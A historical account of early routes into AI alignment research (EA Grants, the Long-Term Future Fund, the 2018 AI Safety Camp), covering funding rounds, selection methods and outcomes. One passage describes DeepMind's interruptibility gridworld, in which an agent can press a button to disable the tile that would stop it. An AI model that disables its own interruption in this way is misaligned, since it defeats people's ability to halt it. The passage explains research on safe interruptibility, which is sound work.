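# Upskilling stipends and research camps as entry routes into AI alignment work, 2018 to 2019

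## How people entered alignment research around 2018, and who could pay them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Grant documents from 2018 and 2019 often use the wider term "AI safety". In those years a handful of small funders began paying people with little or no research record to move into this work. They gave upskilling stipends, which cover living costs, computing or travel while a person studies and don't require a research result. They also funded research camps, which are short residential events where newcomers work in teams on a research question, and career-transition grants, which let someone from another field spend months trying alignment work.

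Most of these funders belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, gave small grants to individuals through its EA Grants program. It also hosted the Long-Term Future Fund (the Fund), a pool of donations whose managers recommend grants to improve the long-term future. The AI Safety Camp began in 2018. The EA Hotel in England gave its guests free room and board.

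A conventional research funder can read an applicant's papers, but most of these applicants had few or none. Funders had to decide how to choose among people who had not yet done the work.

### The field in 2018

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (May 2018) still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) an "emerging field" in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which they wrote to gather the field's references in one accessible place. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition of alignment and quoted a simple one from the researcher Paul Christiano, that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.

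Alignment work varied widely. *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), the proposal that Tom McGrath, Chris Pasek and four other organizers wrote for the first camp, offered projects in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an agent should reason and decide), machine learning safety, human values, and policy and strategy. A machine learning team might write several algorithms and test them in a "gridworld", a small simulated environment from the AI laboratory DeepMind for studying unsafe behavior. An agent foundations team might not need to write any code. Skill in one area was weak evidence of skill in another, so a funder could hardly give every applicant the same test.

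Few people worked on alignment full time. In the online discussion *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, one contributor cited a September 2018 count of 37 researchers with a safety focus and 38 more who worked on safety part-time. Most of the 37 were concerned with AGI and at PhD level or above. The 37 did not include the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on alignment theory. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research group in the same city, estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers. The number was uncertain because new PhD students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on. A third contributor roughly estimated that 10,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and would have been surprised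 to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

These counts agree with *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post that gave about 100 full-time researchers as the generally accepted order of magnitude. Later reconstructions are less useful, so one person's spreadsheet is still the best evidence for 2018. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 in non-technical work, but its growth curve gives every organization its 2025 size from the year it was founded. When a reader objected that the result for 2015 was too high, the author agreed.

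### The usual ways in

McGrath, Pasek and their co-organizers listed where a camp participant might go next, and their list covers the ordinary routes into the field. A newcomer could seek a full-time internship at DeepMind, at CHAI or at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford. Safety organizations had research posts, and research engineering jobs for people who could program. Anyone who could afford it could work independently, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave research grants. The organizers noted that successful publications might lead to new funding, but this was difficult for beginners because they had to publish first.

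The other route was a doctorate, usually in machine learning. It took several years and provided a modest income, a supervisor and a recognized credential. The organizers cited the "large time investment and opportunity cost" of a PhD or master's degree as a reason for people who were unsure to try a camp first, though they did not present the camp as a full replacement. A PhD place also did not guarantee a supervisor who worked on the subject the student wanted to study. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) quotes an application from Sören Mindermann, who was starting a machine learning PhD at Oxford and had arranged for Allan Dafoe of FHI to co-supervise him so that he could concentrate on AI strategy. His stipend was £15,000 a year, and he asked the Fund for enough to roughly double it.

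Internships and summer programs took less time, and unlike strangers, applicants who had done one had worked under the eye of a researcher. Habryka (2019) described several recipients of the Fund's November 2019 grants who had come through FHI or the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. In one case, an FHI researcher could tell the managers that the applicant had performed well there. People without such a placement had to find another way to show what they could do.

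### Too few people to supervise

The camp's organizers thought the field had plenty of willing beginners and too few experts to train or organize them. They expected to fill about 20 places easily from the responses to a registration form. Informal enquiries suggested that experienced researchers would spend a few hours advising a project at the start and a few more on the draft at the end, but that ongoing commitments would be harder to get.

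Later applications from the camp made the same point. In his funding application for the third camp, printed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Johannes Heidecke wrote that established researchers did not have time to supervise many students. The organizers added in their application for the fourth camp that individual mentoring demanded more of experts than guiding a team did, and that internships and MIRI's summer program had limited capacity and were centered on the United States. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the April grant, also had the sense that people in Europe lacked opportunities to work productively on alignment.

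Heidecke called the field "talent-constrained" even though many newcomers had no position in it. These could both be true if the field lacked experienced people. Ought, a nonprofit trying to apply alignment ideas in practice, received only $10,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) because the fund's managers understood that hiring limited it more than money did. An established organization could therefore have money and struggle to hire while a beginner had no job or income.

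In November 2018, a reader made a similar point in a comment on the forum version of that announcement (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018). The commenter argued that larger, safer organizations were short of good hires and limited in how fast they could grow, while small, unproven projects were short of money and advisors. The commenter put the funding gap for small, new projects aimed at the long term at more than $1 million. One of the Fund's managers basically agreed, and would have been comfortable giving small projects around $1 million using the Fund's existing methods, but preferred that other funders provide anything beyond that.

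Much of this testimony comes from people who were asking for money to relieve the shortage, which makes it somewhat less reliable, but the head counts support it. There were perhaps a hundred researchers in the world, several of them students or interns, so twenty newcomers at a single camp were a large group relative to the field.

Camps and stipends may not have been the right remedy. A commenter on *What is the AI Safety Camp?* asked why the movement did not invite experts to propose projects within existing academic institutions, where a principal investigator would employ junior researchers and guide them systematically. The commenter also made a fair demand for evidence that national agencies such as the Belgian FWO or the German DFG would refuse to fund AI safety. The proposal would have given junior researchers far closer supervision than a camp could, but it needed investigators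 who knew the subject and had time to spare. Those people were in short supply, while funders could at least give beginners money immediately.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Until the autumn of 2018 the Fund had one manager, Nick Beckstead, who supported established organizations. In his last round, the Fund gave about $917,000 to four of them. MIRI received $488,994, and the rest went to CEA itself, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) lists these grants together with those from a sister fund.

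CEA announced in its *EA Funds* update that Beckstead would step down, then replaced him with a team. Matt Fallshaw chaired it, and the other managers were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an advisor alongside Jonas Vollmer. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA argued that five people could put more effort into each decision and publish fuller explanations. It also expected the managers' combined personal networks to reach further into the community in search of grants. Relying on these networks put outsiders at a disadvantage, because they reached people the managers already knew first.

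The managers knew the alignment world well, but evaluating its research was not their main job. Fallshaw, a company founder, divided his time between MIRI and his home in Melbourne. Habryka worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers published. In July 2019 Fallshaw left and Wage became chair, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) did not recruit managers specifically for their backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research until 2020, when it added Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal after Zhu left.

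The Fund opened public applications, usually for about a month, and anyone could apply. For the April 2019 round, the managers combined independent votes with discussion until they agreed. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the public explanation, so these explanations are more a case for the grant than a record of the debate, although Habryka in particular described his doubts at length.

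CEA had final approval over grants recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund. When the Fund first published its April 2019 list, it warned that every entry was only a recommendation until CEA had completed its due diligence (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). CEA rejected a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, for work on burnout and productivity, because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The Fund's managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA rejected it as outside the Fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead. Another donor took over a separate $28,000 recommendation before CEA had decided on it.

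The new team made four rounds of grants by the end of 2019.

| Round | Payout date | Total | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | November 30, 2018 | $95,500 | 5 |
| April 2019 | March 21, 2019 | $875,150 | 21 |
| August 2019 | August 31, 2019 | $415,697 | 13 |
| November 2019 | November 22, 2019 | $466,000 | 15 |

Habryka reported the last round's total as $466,000 in one place and $471,000 in another; the fifteen entries add up to $466,000. Only part of each round's money went to newcomers, since the Fund also paid for things like forecasting platforms, biosecurity projects and the general budgets of established organizations.

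The Fund's managers wanted to finish the first round before the season in which most donors give, so they kept the application window very short. They still received over 50 applications from smaller projects and judged about $250,000 worth of them fundable, more than they had expected. They granted $45,500 to three of these projects and another $50,000 to MIRI and Ought. They left some of the roughly $120,000 available unspent because they had no time to evaluate many applications that looked promising.

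An unexpected donation of about $715,000 enlarged the second round. It arrived after the application had been open for about a month, and the managers reopened the application for two more weeks. The donation was equal to four-fifths of what they distributed in that round. In November 2018 they had estimated that they could comfortably give away about $2 million over a calendar year, with 40 percent going to smaller projects. They gave away about $1.76 million across the three rounds of 2019.

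More money gave the managers little say over what people proposed. Habryka wrote in the August 2019 report that he could mostly choose among the people who applied, and had little ability to create new projects. He said many of the projects he recommended were among the few available of a kind he thought important, and that they had passed "a moderate bar for quality". He could imagine other people he would have been more excited to fund if they had applied. He also estimated, very roughly, that the August grants were about 25 percent less cost-effective than the April grants.

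## EA Grants: an open call scored by rubric

EA Grants began in June 2017, more than a year before the Long-Term Future Fund's new managers opened their first round. It had the most formal selection process of the early programs, at least in its first round, when CEA staff scored written applications against a rubric without seeing the applicants' names.

Dalton (2017), in *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants*, offered individuals up to £100,000 each from a total of £500,000, which a large donor had already provided. Applicants could propose almost anything that served the aims of effective altruism, from writing a book to founding a charity. People who wanted to change fields could ask for money to take a master's degree or a PhD, do an unpaid internship, or take several months off work to figure out their next career steps. Dalton had smaller grants in mind for career changes, such as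 £10,000 over three months, and wrote that smaller requests would have a proportionately better chance. Applications were due about three weeks after the announcement. CEA saw study as one of the main uses of the money and wanted to decide before the academic year began.

### How CEA scored the applications

Dalton listed four criteria. Applicants had to show that they understood effective altruism and were committed to it. They needed proven ability and drive, including the ability to finish what they planned. CEA would judge the project plan by its expected value, so a risky project could beat a safe one. It would also consider how the project fitted into the applicant's career, possibly with less weight for senior people. Because a project could count for what it would enable the applicant to do later, people who only wanted to study could also compete.

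The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective Altruism Grants project update* (2017) describes how CEA screened 722 applications, more than it had expected. Three staff members rejected 413 applications, about 57 percent, that clearly did not meet the criteria. They scored the other 309 on track record, values and plans, weighting each category by how well it was expected to predict a project's success, and ranked applicants by their weighted totals. Where scores or opinions diverged widely, the staff discussed the applicant before choosing whom to interview.

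CEA interviewed 63 people. Most had three ten-minute interviews, with each interviewer focusing on one category, but candidates the staff knew well had only one. If nobody on the team could judge an applicant's skills, CEA arranged another interview with a technical expert. The interviewers adjusted the written scores, and CEA went down the new ranking, assigning money until the funds ran out. CEA then changed the amounts to reflect its confidence in each score, the risks of the project, what would happen without the grant, and how useful extra money would be to the applicant.

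CEA's report does not give the weights, but they mattered a great deal to newcomers. Suppose assessors marked each category out of ten. A newcomer to AI safety gets 1 for track record, 9 for values and 8 for plans, while a rival who has already run several projects gets 8, 6 and 5 in the same categories. These marks, and the weights in the table, are invented.

| Invented weights: track record / values / plans | Newcomer's score | Experienced rival's score |
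|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| One third each | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 7.1 | 6.1 |

The newcomer trails by seven points on track record and leads by three on both values and plans, so the newcomer wins whenever track record counts for less than 30 percent of the total, however CEA divides the rest. A minimum track record requirement would have excluded the newcomer, whereas a weighted score allowed strong values and plans to make up for having done very little.

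CEA had little evidence about which category predicted success, because this was the program's first round and no EA Grants had been completed. Staff presumably set the weights using their best judgment.

CEA said it particularly valued "value alignment", meaning that the applicant shared the aims of effective altruism. It considered this even more important than a well-defined project, because grantees would inevitably have some freedom in how they worked. A track record did not have to consist of publications, since CEA preferred people who had done projects well as volunteers or for other selfless reasons. These preferences helped a committed effective altruist with no papers more than they helped a capable machine learning student from outside the movement, because CEA treated involvement in the community as evidence of the right values. Hiding names made it harder for assessors to favor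 their friends, but an applicant who had organized a local EA group could still describe that work and get credit for it.

### Who received money to study or enter AI safety

CEA chose 22 people, about 3 percent of those who applied and a third of those it interviewed. It allocated £369,924 and held back the rest of the £500,000 so it could give some recipients more if they performed well. It passed another 11 candidates to Open Philanthropy.

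Three of the grants on CEA's published list went to people who wanted to learn about AI safety or make a start in machine learning research:

- Girish Sastry received £6,180 to study machine learning on his own through projects. He planned to learn the areas most relevant to technical AI safety, work directly with a safety researcher in the short run, and contribute to the field formally later on.
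- Jade Leung received £8,000 for "accelerated learning experiences" in global governance and the theory of international cooperation. She also wanted to learn enough about AI safety research to engage with the people doing it.
- Zac Kenton received £5,710 for initial machine learning research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and for publishing the results.

Sastry's grant is the clearest early example of an upskilling stipend. The three grants totaled £19,890, about 5 percent of the money CEA allocated. Matthew Gentzel's £17,650 grant also paid for some self-study, along with policy writing and research on modeling risks, but its description did not mention AI.

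People with more established AI projects received larger sums. Amanda Askell got £28,630 to write a book on the ethics and risks of AI with Hilary Greaves of the University of Oxford. Katja Grace got £18,385 to pay for a part-time employee at AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting. The largest grant, £58,825, went to Oliver Habryka to build a new version of LessWrong.

The list gives amounts and purposes but no scores or reasons. A reader of the project update asked CEA to explain further why it had picked these grants and how it had set the amounts, which varied a lot. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Sastry was selected for his plans, his values or something he had already done. The Long-Term Future Fund's later reports are far more useful on this point, even though its selection process was less formal.

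### What the first round cost and what went wrong

CEA was fairly open about its mistakes. It did little to advertise the program at first, then announced it in the EA Newsletter shortly before the deadline, which it extended by two days. Because it had underestimated the number of applications, it spent less time on each one than it wanted, and it replied late without properly telling applicants why. Many applicants proposed studies and charities that the staff felt unqualified to assess. CEA turned most of them down and referred some to Open Philanthropy.

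CEA's worst mistake for aspiring researchers was inviting them to apply for money for a master's or PhD. It later determined that its charitable objects, the legal purposes for which it could spend money, did not cover educational expenses. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider some of these applicants. CEA could still fund independent study like Sastry's, but not graduate degrees, the most conventional training in research.

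Staff also had conflicts of interest. They often knew the best applicants, because many of them were deeply involved in the community. One assessor had applied for a grant himself, so CEA kept him out of all discussions of his application and hid his score and ranking from him. Other staff declared their conflicts with finalists and stepped aside. These precautions were sensible, but the same problem would have arisen in any round that looked for value alignment among people the staff already knew.

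The process took a lot of staff time for the amount of money distributed. CEA had spent about 740 hours and expected to spend another 100, so it distributed roughly £600 per hour. It estimated that Open Philanthropy distributed about £20,000 per hour, assuming that Open Philanthropy could have given away the same sum in about 25 hours. A commenter who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought that evaluating so many applications would have taken substantially longer.

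CEA argued that the effort was worthwhile because it reached projects too small for large foundations to notice. It estimated that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened without its grants. The others would have received less time, as the grantees looked for money elsewhere, took paid work or went into debt. CEA made these guesses before most of the work could have been finished.

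### The delayed second round

In December 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would run EA Grants throughout 2018 with a budget of around £2 million. In February it said that applications would open by the end of the month, but they did not open until September 17. CEA explained in *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018) that it had lacked the staff to process the applications it expected, and had chosen to spend its time on a grants program for local EA groups and on retreats instead.

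In the meantime CEA accepted applications by referral, so most people could not apply. It sent links to the form to community members whose judgment it trusted, and agreed to fund 22 grants worth about $850,000. That was nearly twice the £369,924 it had committed in the first round through the open call, which was about $480,000 at the exchange rate Dalton had used. The referrals took much less staff time, but CEA acknowledged that they made it less likely to find people outside its networks. It also thought some people might never have developed a good project because they did not know money was available.

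Other funders were confused too. When Nick Beckstead stepped down from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2018, he encouraged people with small projects to apply to EA Grants, which he expected to have more time to vet them. But at that point, people could apply to EA Grants only with a referral.

For the September round, CEA added a short first form and let at most 100 applicants go on to the longer one. It expected to reject some plausible candidates as a result. The long form asked for three references, which a newcomer who knew nobody in the field might have found hard to supply.

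Other changes were better for newcomers. CEA now asked how valuable the project would be, whether the person was suited to it, and what would happen without the grant. It counted the applicant's gains in skills and experience as a form of success, even if the project achieved little else. It expected the last question to favor lesser-known people, who would find it harder to raise money elsewhere. CEA still would not pay tuition, but it would consider living expenses during an internship.

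Two of the recent grants CEA gave as examples were for career transitions. One helped a researcher move from traditional political science into AI politics and strategy, and the other let some recent graduates spend six months on short projects while they decided which cause to work on. CEA did not name the recipients or give the amounts.

### Ross's review and the end of the program

Nicole Ross, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, joined CEA in December 2018 to run EA Grants full time. Until then, staff with other jobs had managed it part-time. In November 2019 she published a review (Ross 2019) that was much harsher than CEA's earlier account of its mistakes.

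She found that CEA had not kept well-organized records of who had applied and which applications were under evaluation, approved or rejected. Staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully documenting them, so CEA had trouble keeping track of what it owed and who was waiting for an answer. At least one person waited about a year to be paid after being promised a grant. Ross had originally put the longest delays at six months and corrected the figure after learning of this case. She knew of cases in which late payment had contributed to financial or career difficulties, and she apologized on CEA's behalf. Someone who had left a job to study could hardly have absorbed such a delay, though an established organization might have.

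Ross described the program's track record as "mixed". Some grants seemed quite exciting to her, some seemed promising, and some raised concerns, while she lacked the information to judge others. She did not say how many fell into each group or how the AI grants had done. CEA had not consistently evaluated grants after making them, so it had no good way to find out whether its 2017 scores had predicted how well grants turned out. Ross set up a process for these evaluations and promised to publish an account of the grants she had evaluated herself, but it had not appeared by 2022.

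A commenter on Ross's review disputed one of her explanations, that CEA had failed to make clear what part EA Grants played among other funders. The commenter replied that Ross's predecessors had made it very clear by presenting the program as a major source of money for new projects and repeatedly announcing a large open round. The commenter thought CEA had promised too much, and that this had probably worsened the shortage of money for such projects by misleading applicants and donors.

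The figures support this criticism. CEA had announced a combined 2019 budget of $3.7 million for EA Grants and its grants to local groups, yet EA Grants gave out less than $200,000 in 2019 and early 2020. Ross had made 11 grants worth about $150,000 by the time of her review. A lack of staff explains why CEA fell behind, but not why it kept announcing ambitious plans when it only started looking for a full-time evaluator in the summer of 2018.

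Ross accepted that CEA had given people the wrong idea of how much money was available. She was less sure that money was the main shortage, and thought applicants and grantees probably needed support and feedback more. She also doubted that EA Grants still did enough that no other funder did, since many of the same people applied to EA Funds, the group of funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund. She did see some value in looking for applicants in person. After meeting people at events in Prague and Stockholm, she made two grants she would not otherwise have felt confident making.

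The Centre for Effective Altruism stopped considering new grants in 2020, and its *Effective Altruism Grants (2017-2020)* now directs applicants to EA Funds. The commenter had worried that this would leave less money for individuals, because EA Funds also supported established organizations. Ross expected EA Funds to cover the gap if donations kept growing as they had from 2018 to 2019, when they rose by about $1.3 million, but recognized that the number of good applications might grow too.

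## The first AI Safety Camp, Gran Canaria, April 2018

In early 2018, while CEA was accepting EA Grants applications only by referral, a group of volunteers created another way to enter AI safety. Their camp brought about 20 people to a hostel on Gran Canaria for ten days to work in teams on research questions they had chosen themselves. The camp accepted more than three-quarters of its applicants, compared with 3 percent in the first round of EA Grants.

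### How the camp began

According to the organizers' June 2018 report, which Linda Linsefors co-wrote, the camp grew out of her search for AI safety researchers to work with. She had a PhD in theoretical physics and a job in Sweden developing tools to analyze networks. She had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year and hoped to work on safety full time.

In November 2017 she went to the Effective Altruism Global London conference to look for a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in her position. After talking to people in the corridors, she had a vague plan to rent a place and invite others to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard her describing it and wanted to explore the idea further. She then met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, while staying at an acquaintance's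 home, and the two of them set up a Facebook group and a form for people to register interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist with a master's degree in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first call. The core team formed within a week.

None of the five was an established alignment researcher, although McGrath had an internship at FHI from January 2018 and Kristoffersson had done contract work there. They were in much the same position as the people they wanted to help. They knew what beginners lacked, but they couldn't supervise research.

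The organizers first planned a full camp for July 2018, in Berlin or the UK. Maia Pasek, who died before the camp began, suggested Las Palmas on Gran Canaria, and the organizers decided to run a small pilot there in April. The island was cheap, and people who lived there could arrange the venue. Greg Colbourn, who was planning the EA Hotel, booked an apartment for 12.

After 32 people applied, the organizers booked an entire hostel instead and ran the full camp in April, which left them three months less to plan.

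### An "on-ramp" without teachers

The organizers published their proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, in early February, about ten days before applications closed. They described the camp as an "on-ramp" that would take people from interest in AI safety to active research. They also wanted to test a new way of building a research field that was short of skilled people.

The camp was for people who already believed AI safety was important. The organizers didn't try to persuade researchers in neighboring fields because they considered that a very different project and a poor match for this one. Linsefors contrasted the camp, which had no teachers, with a summer school planned for that August in Prague. Teams could, however, correspond with experienced advisors. Participants needed enough knowledge between them to do research, but individuals could arrive without research experience or with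 gaps that teammates would fill.

Advisors would give only a few hours to each project, so the choice of question mattered a great deal. The organizers wanted questions that were closely related to current work and that a team could divide among its members and make progress on quickly. They suggested looking in the "future work" sections of recent papers. They acknowledged that this would favor small extensions of existing research over new approaches, but thought this was acceptable because some participants might do riskier work later. The approach was poorly suited to agent foundations, one of the camp's four topics, where many of the problems are conceptual and open-ended.

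The proposal's gridworld example was an imaginary project on interruptibility, meaning whether an AI system lets people stop it. In the gridworld that DeepMind (2017) had released for this problem, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. The direct route passes a pink tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the tile by stepping on a purple button, but this lengthens the route. DeepMind's researchers wanted the agent to take the direct route and risk interruption, but an agent whose only objective is to reach the goal has a reason to press the button.

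In the organizers' example, advisors pick out the team's most promising ideas and point out flaws in the others. A DeepMind engineer gives the team tips on building a new gridworld. The team shares its code online, finishes a draft at the camp, and has a paper accepted at a workshop of NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organizers noted that participants could use the code as evidence of their engineering ability. For someone with no publications, the code might be the first work an employer or funder could inspect.

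### How the organizers chose participants

The organizers invited all 32 applicants to a call interview. Schoots was in charge of interviews, and Markus Salmela helped with the calls. They accepted 25 people, or 78 percent, on the condition that each found a research team.

The accepted applicants listed the topics they wanted to work on, and the organizers then arranged a series of calls to form five teams around the most popular ones. Four of the 25 could not come, which left 21. *AISC 1*, the camp's statistics sheet, lists slightly different figures: 31 applicants, 27 accepted and 20 who attended. By either count, the organizers rejected only a few applicants.

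The organizers said most of the applications were of high quality, but did not publish the questions they asked or their reasons for accepting and rejecting people. Much of the selection probably happened before the interviews. Applicants had to hear about the camp through a small network of online groups, apply within days, and set aside several weeks for preparation and ten days for the camp. Doing all this showed some commitment, but it also required free time and the right contacts.

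An interview might have been enough for such a low-stakes decision. If the organizers misjudged someone, they lost a place at a hostel and some of a team's time, whereas a funder that misjudged an applicant for a self-study grant could lose several thousand pounds. The organizers could also watch participants work for ten days and learn far more than they would from a call.

### Six weeks online and ten days together

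The teams prepared for about six weeks over calls and Slack, with some meetings in person, so that they would not have to spend the camp reading papers. Each team decided how to use the time. Some divided up the reading, and others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. For the July camp, the organizers had envisaged several months of online work at five to ten hours a week, followed by two weeks together.

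| Day | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival and opening ceremony |
| 2–3 | Team research |
| 4 | Presentations of research ideas, half a day off |
| 5 | Team debugging, research ducking, team research |
| 6 | Hamming circles, research ducking, team research |
| 7 | Day off |
| 8 | Team research |
| 9 | Team research, talk on the game-playing system AlphaZero, career circle |
| 10 | Team research, final presentations, closing ceremony |
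| 11 | Feedback forms and departure |

Teams did research on seven of these days. The organizers increased the workload gradually and put breaks in the middle so that teams could work intensively without burning out.

The support sessions on days 5 and 6 were meant to help teams that had got stuck. Participants did research ducking in pairs, a practice named after programmers who find errors by explaining their code aloud to a rubber duck. In a Hamming circle, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, a small group helps each member think about an important problem. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research. The organizers recommended that future sessions be optional and held in the evening.

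Two experienced mentors from Center for Applied Rationality workshops, Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, were there to help with personal problems or conflicts within teams. Everyone got along well, so the mentors held only a handful of one-on-one conversations. Participants also organized activities themselves, including yoga, hikes and a talk on AlphaZero. The organizers strongly recommended leaving room for such activities, because participants could use them to make up for whatever the official program had missed.

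### Who paid

The camp cost €11,572, or about €551 for each of 21 participants. Four donors gave a total of €13,614.

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lotta and Claes Linsefors | €4,000 |
| Greg Colbourn | €3,430 |
| MIRI | €3,223 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | €2,961 |

Private individuals therefore provided more than half of the money, and the largest gift came from two people who share Linda Linsefors's surname. *AISC 1* gives a slightly higher income of €13,705. It puts the cost per person at €579 because it counts 20 participants. Effective Altruism Netherlands held the money in its bank account, and whatever remained went to the Czech organizers of the next camp.

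The whole camp cost about £10,000 at the exchange rate of the time, less than twice as much as Girish Sastry's self-study grant from CEA. The £10,000 excludes the organizers' unpaid work and some items they bought themselves, so repeating the camp with paid staff would have cost considerably more. A stipend also paid for a much longer period of study.

When the organizers published their proposal for the pilot, two funders had already covered its main costs, which were accommodation, meals, and travel for people on low incomes. Applications were still open, so the funders could not have known who would attend. They could judge only the organizers and the plan, and had to trust the organizers to choose the participants.

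### What the teams worked on

The Gridworld team used the same simulated environments as the proposal's imaginary project. It worked on side effects, the harm an agent can do while pursuing its goal because nobody told it to avoid that harm. One of DeepMind's gridworlds tests whether an agent will change its behavior to avoid irreversible side effects. By June the team had written a blog post and was preparing to submit its code to DeepMind's public collection. This was close to what the organizers had hoped for, although it was not a paper.

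The Safe AF team worked on theory, and its project took much longer to finish. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what an AI system learns when the result of an action depends partly on how others expect the system to behave. Their example was a self-driving car. Careful driving looks like a good choice in a trial where other drivers do not know how the car will behave. Once everyone knows that such cars are always careful, people start cutting them off and journeys take longer.

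The title refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take one closed box, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. Someone who can predict the agent's policy has put $1 million in the closed box only if he expects the agent to leave the other one. In the researchers' simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box:

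- Taking the closed box earns 10*p* on average.
- Taking both boxes earns 10*p* + 5.
- The agent's overall average is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5*p*.

Taking both boxes looks better by 5, whatever *p* is. But the agent's average earnings rise with *p*, from 5 if it always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes one. Many reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In this problem, such a system can settle only on taking both boxes, the worse policy.

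Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the system's estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks the best-looking action, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one in which every action it takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. They also proved that some systems never settle. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a traveler chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one he predicts the traveler will choose. The best policy is to pick either city with equal probability. A system that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't do this, so it never settles. The researchers suspected that the same would happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is much larger than the reward for winning, but they had only simulations to support this.

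The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, more than three years after the camp. Its acknowledgements include the camp's organizers and funders, along with the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The paper is good evidence that a camp team could start serious research, but weaker evidence of what beginners could do alone, since one of the four researchers, Caspar Oesterheld, had written about learning in Newcomb-like problems by 2018. The camp might still have helped by bringing him together with people who wanted to work on the same question.

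### The two targets after a month

The organizers' two main targets for the July camp were at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising within six months, and at least three participants with funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy within a year. Once the April pilot had grown into a full camp, they worked toward these targets there instead.

In June they thought it was too early to judge the first target, though they found it plausible. Safe AF was writing its paper, and the bounded rationality team had received money from Paul Christiano to continue its work. The organizers had originally expected three of the five teams to leave the July camp with a first draft that advisors found promising. The April teams were well short of this, but they had much less time than the proposal planned.

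The organizers said the camp had met the second target in less than a month. They did not list the people they were counting, and the only new funding they reported was Christiano's. The claim is correct if at least three members of that team shared the money. Linsefors also soon had a research position. CHAI (2018) listed her among MIRI's research interns at a workshop that August.

This target was also easier to reach than it sounds, because it did not require the camp to have made the difference. Many participants were already junior researchers or had decided on AI safety before they came, so some could have found funding or a job within a year without the camp. At least two participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, and another eight reported more motivation or confidence in doing research. These ten cases, about half of those who attended, are the best early evidence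 that the camp affected its participants, but most of that evidence is participants' own accounts of how they felt soon afterward.

A reader of the June report congratulated the organizers on exceeding their goals, but the organizers had claimed to meet only one of the two.

### What went wrong

Twenty participants filled out feedback forms. *AISC 1* lists their average ratings, apparently out of 5.

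| Part of the camp | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Research sprint | 4.5 |
| Location | 4.5 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 |
| Information provided | 4.15 |
| Application process | 3.85 |
| Accommodation | 3.7 |
| Preparation phase | 3.59 |
| Team formation | 3.39 |
| Food | 3.3 |

Nearly everyone who attended gave feedback, so the high rating for the research sprint reflects the group as a whole rather than a few enthusiasts. It shows that people valued the ten days of work, but it doesn't measure the quality of the research.

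Participants gave team formation one of the lowest ratings, and the organizers agreed that it needed to improve. The organizers had accepted people on the condition that they found a team, which left applicants unsure whether they could come. They tried to settle participants, teams and topics all at once, which worked tolerably but was hard to follow. They could instead have chosen participants first and built teams around them, or formed teams first and accepted people who fitted. They could also have settled the topics before either step. One team of five later split in two because a topic seemed too small for all of them, and the organizers recommended a limit of four people per team.

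Preparation was also weaker than the camp itself. Participants rated the preparation's intensity at 2.83 on a separate scale where 3 was ideal, so on average they would have liked slightly more work.

The organizers also had trouble finding advisors, even though the camp was designed to need very little expert time. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, presumably because they were busy. If the organizers waited to write until the teams had chosen topics, replies might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, they would contact people who did not specialize in those topics. They had no time to work out a strategy, so the teams had to approach advisors themselves.

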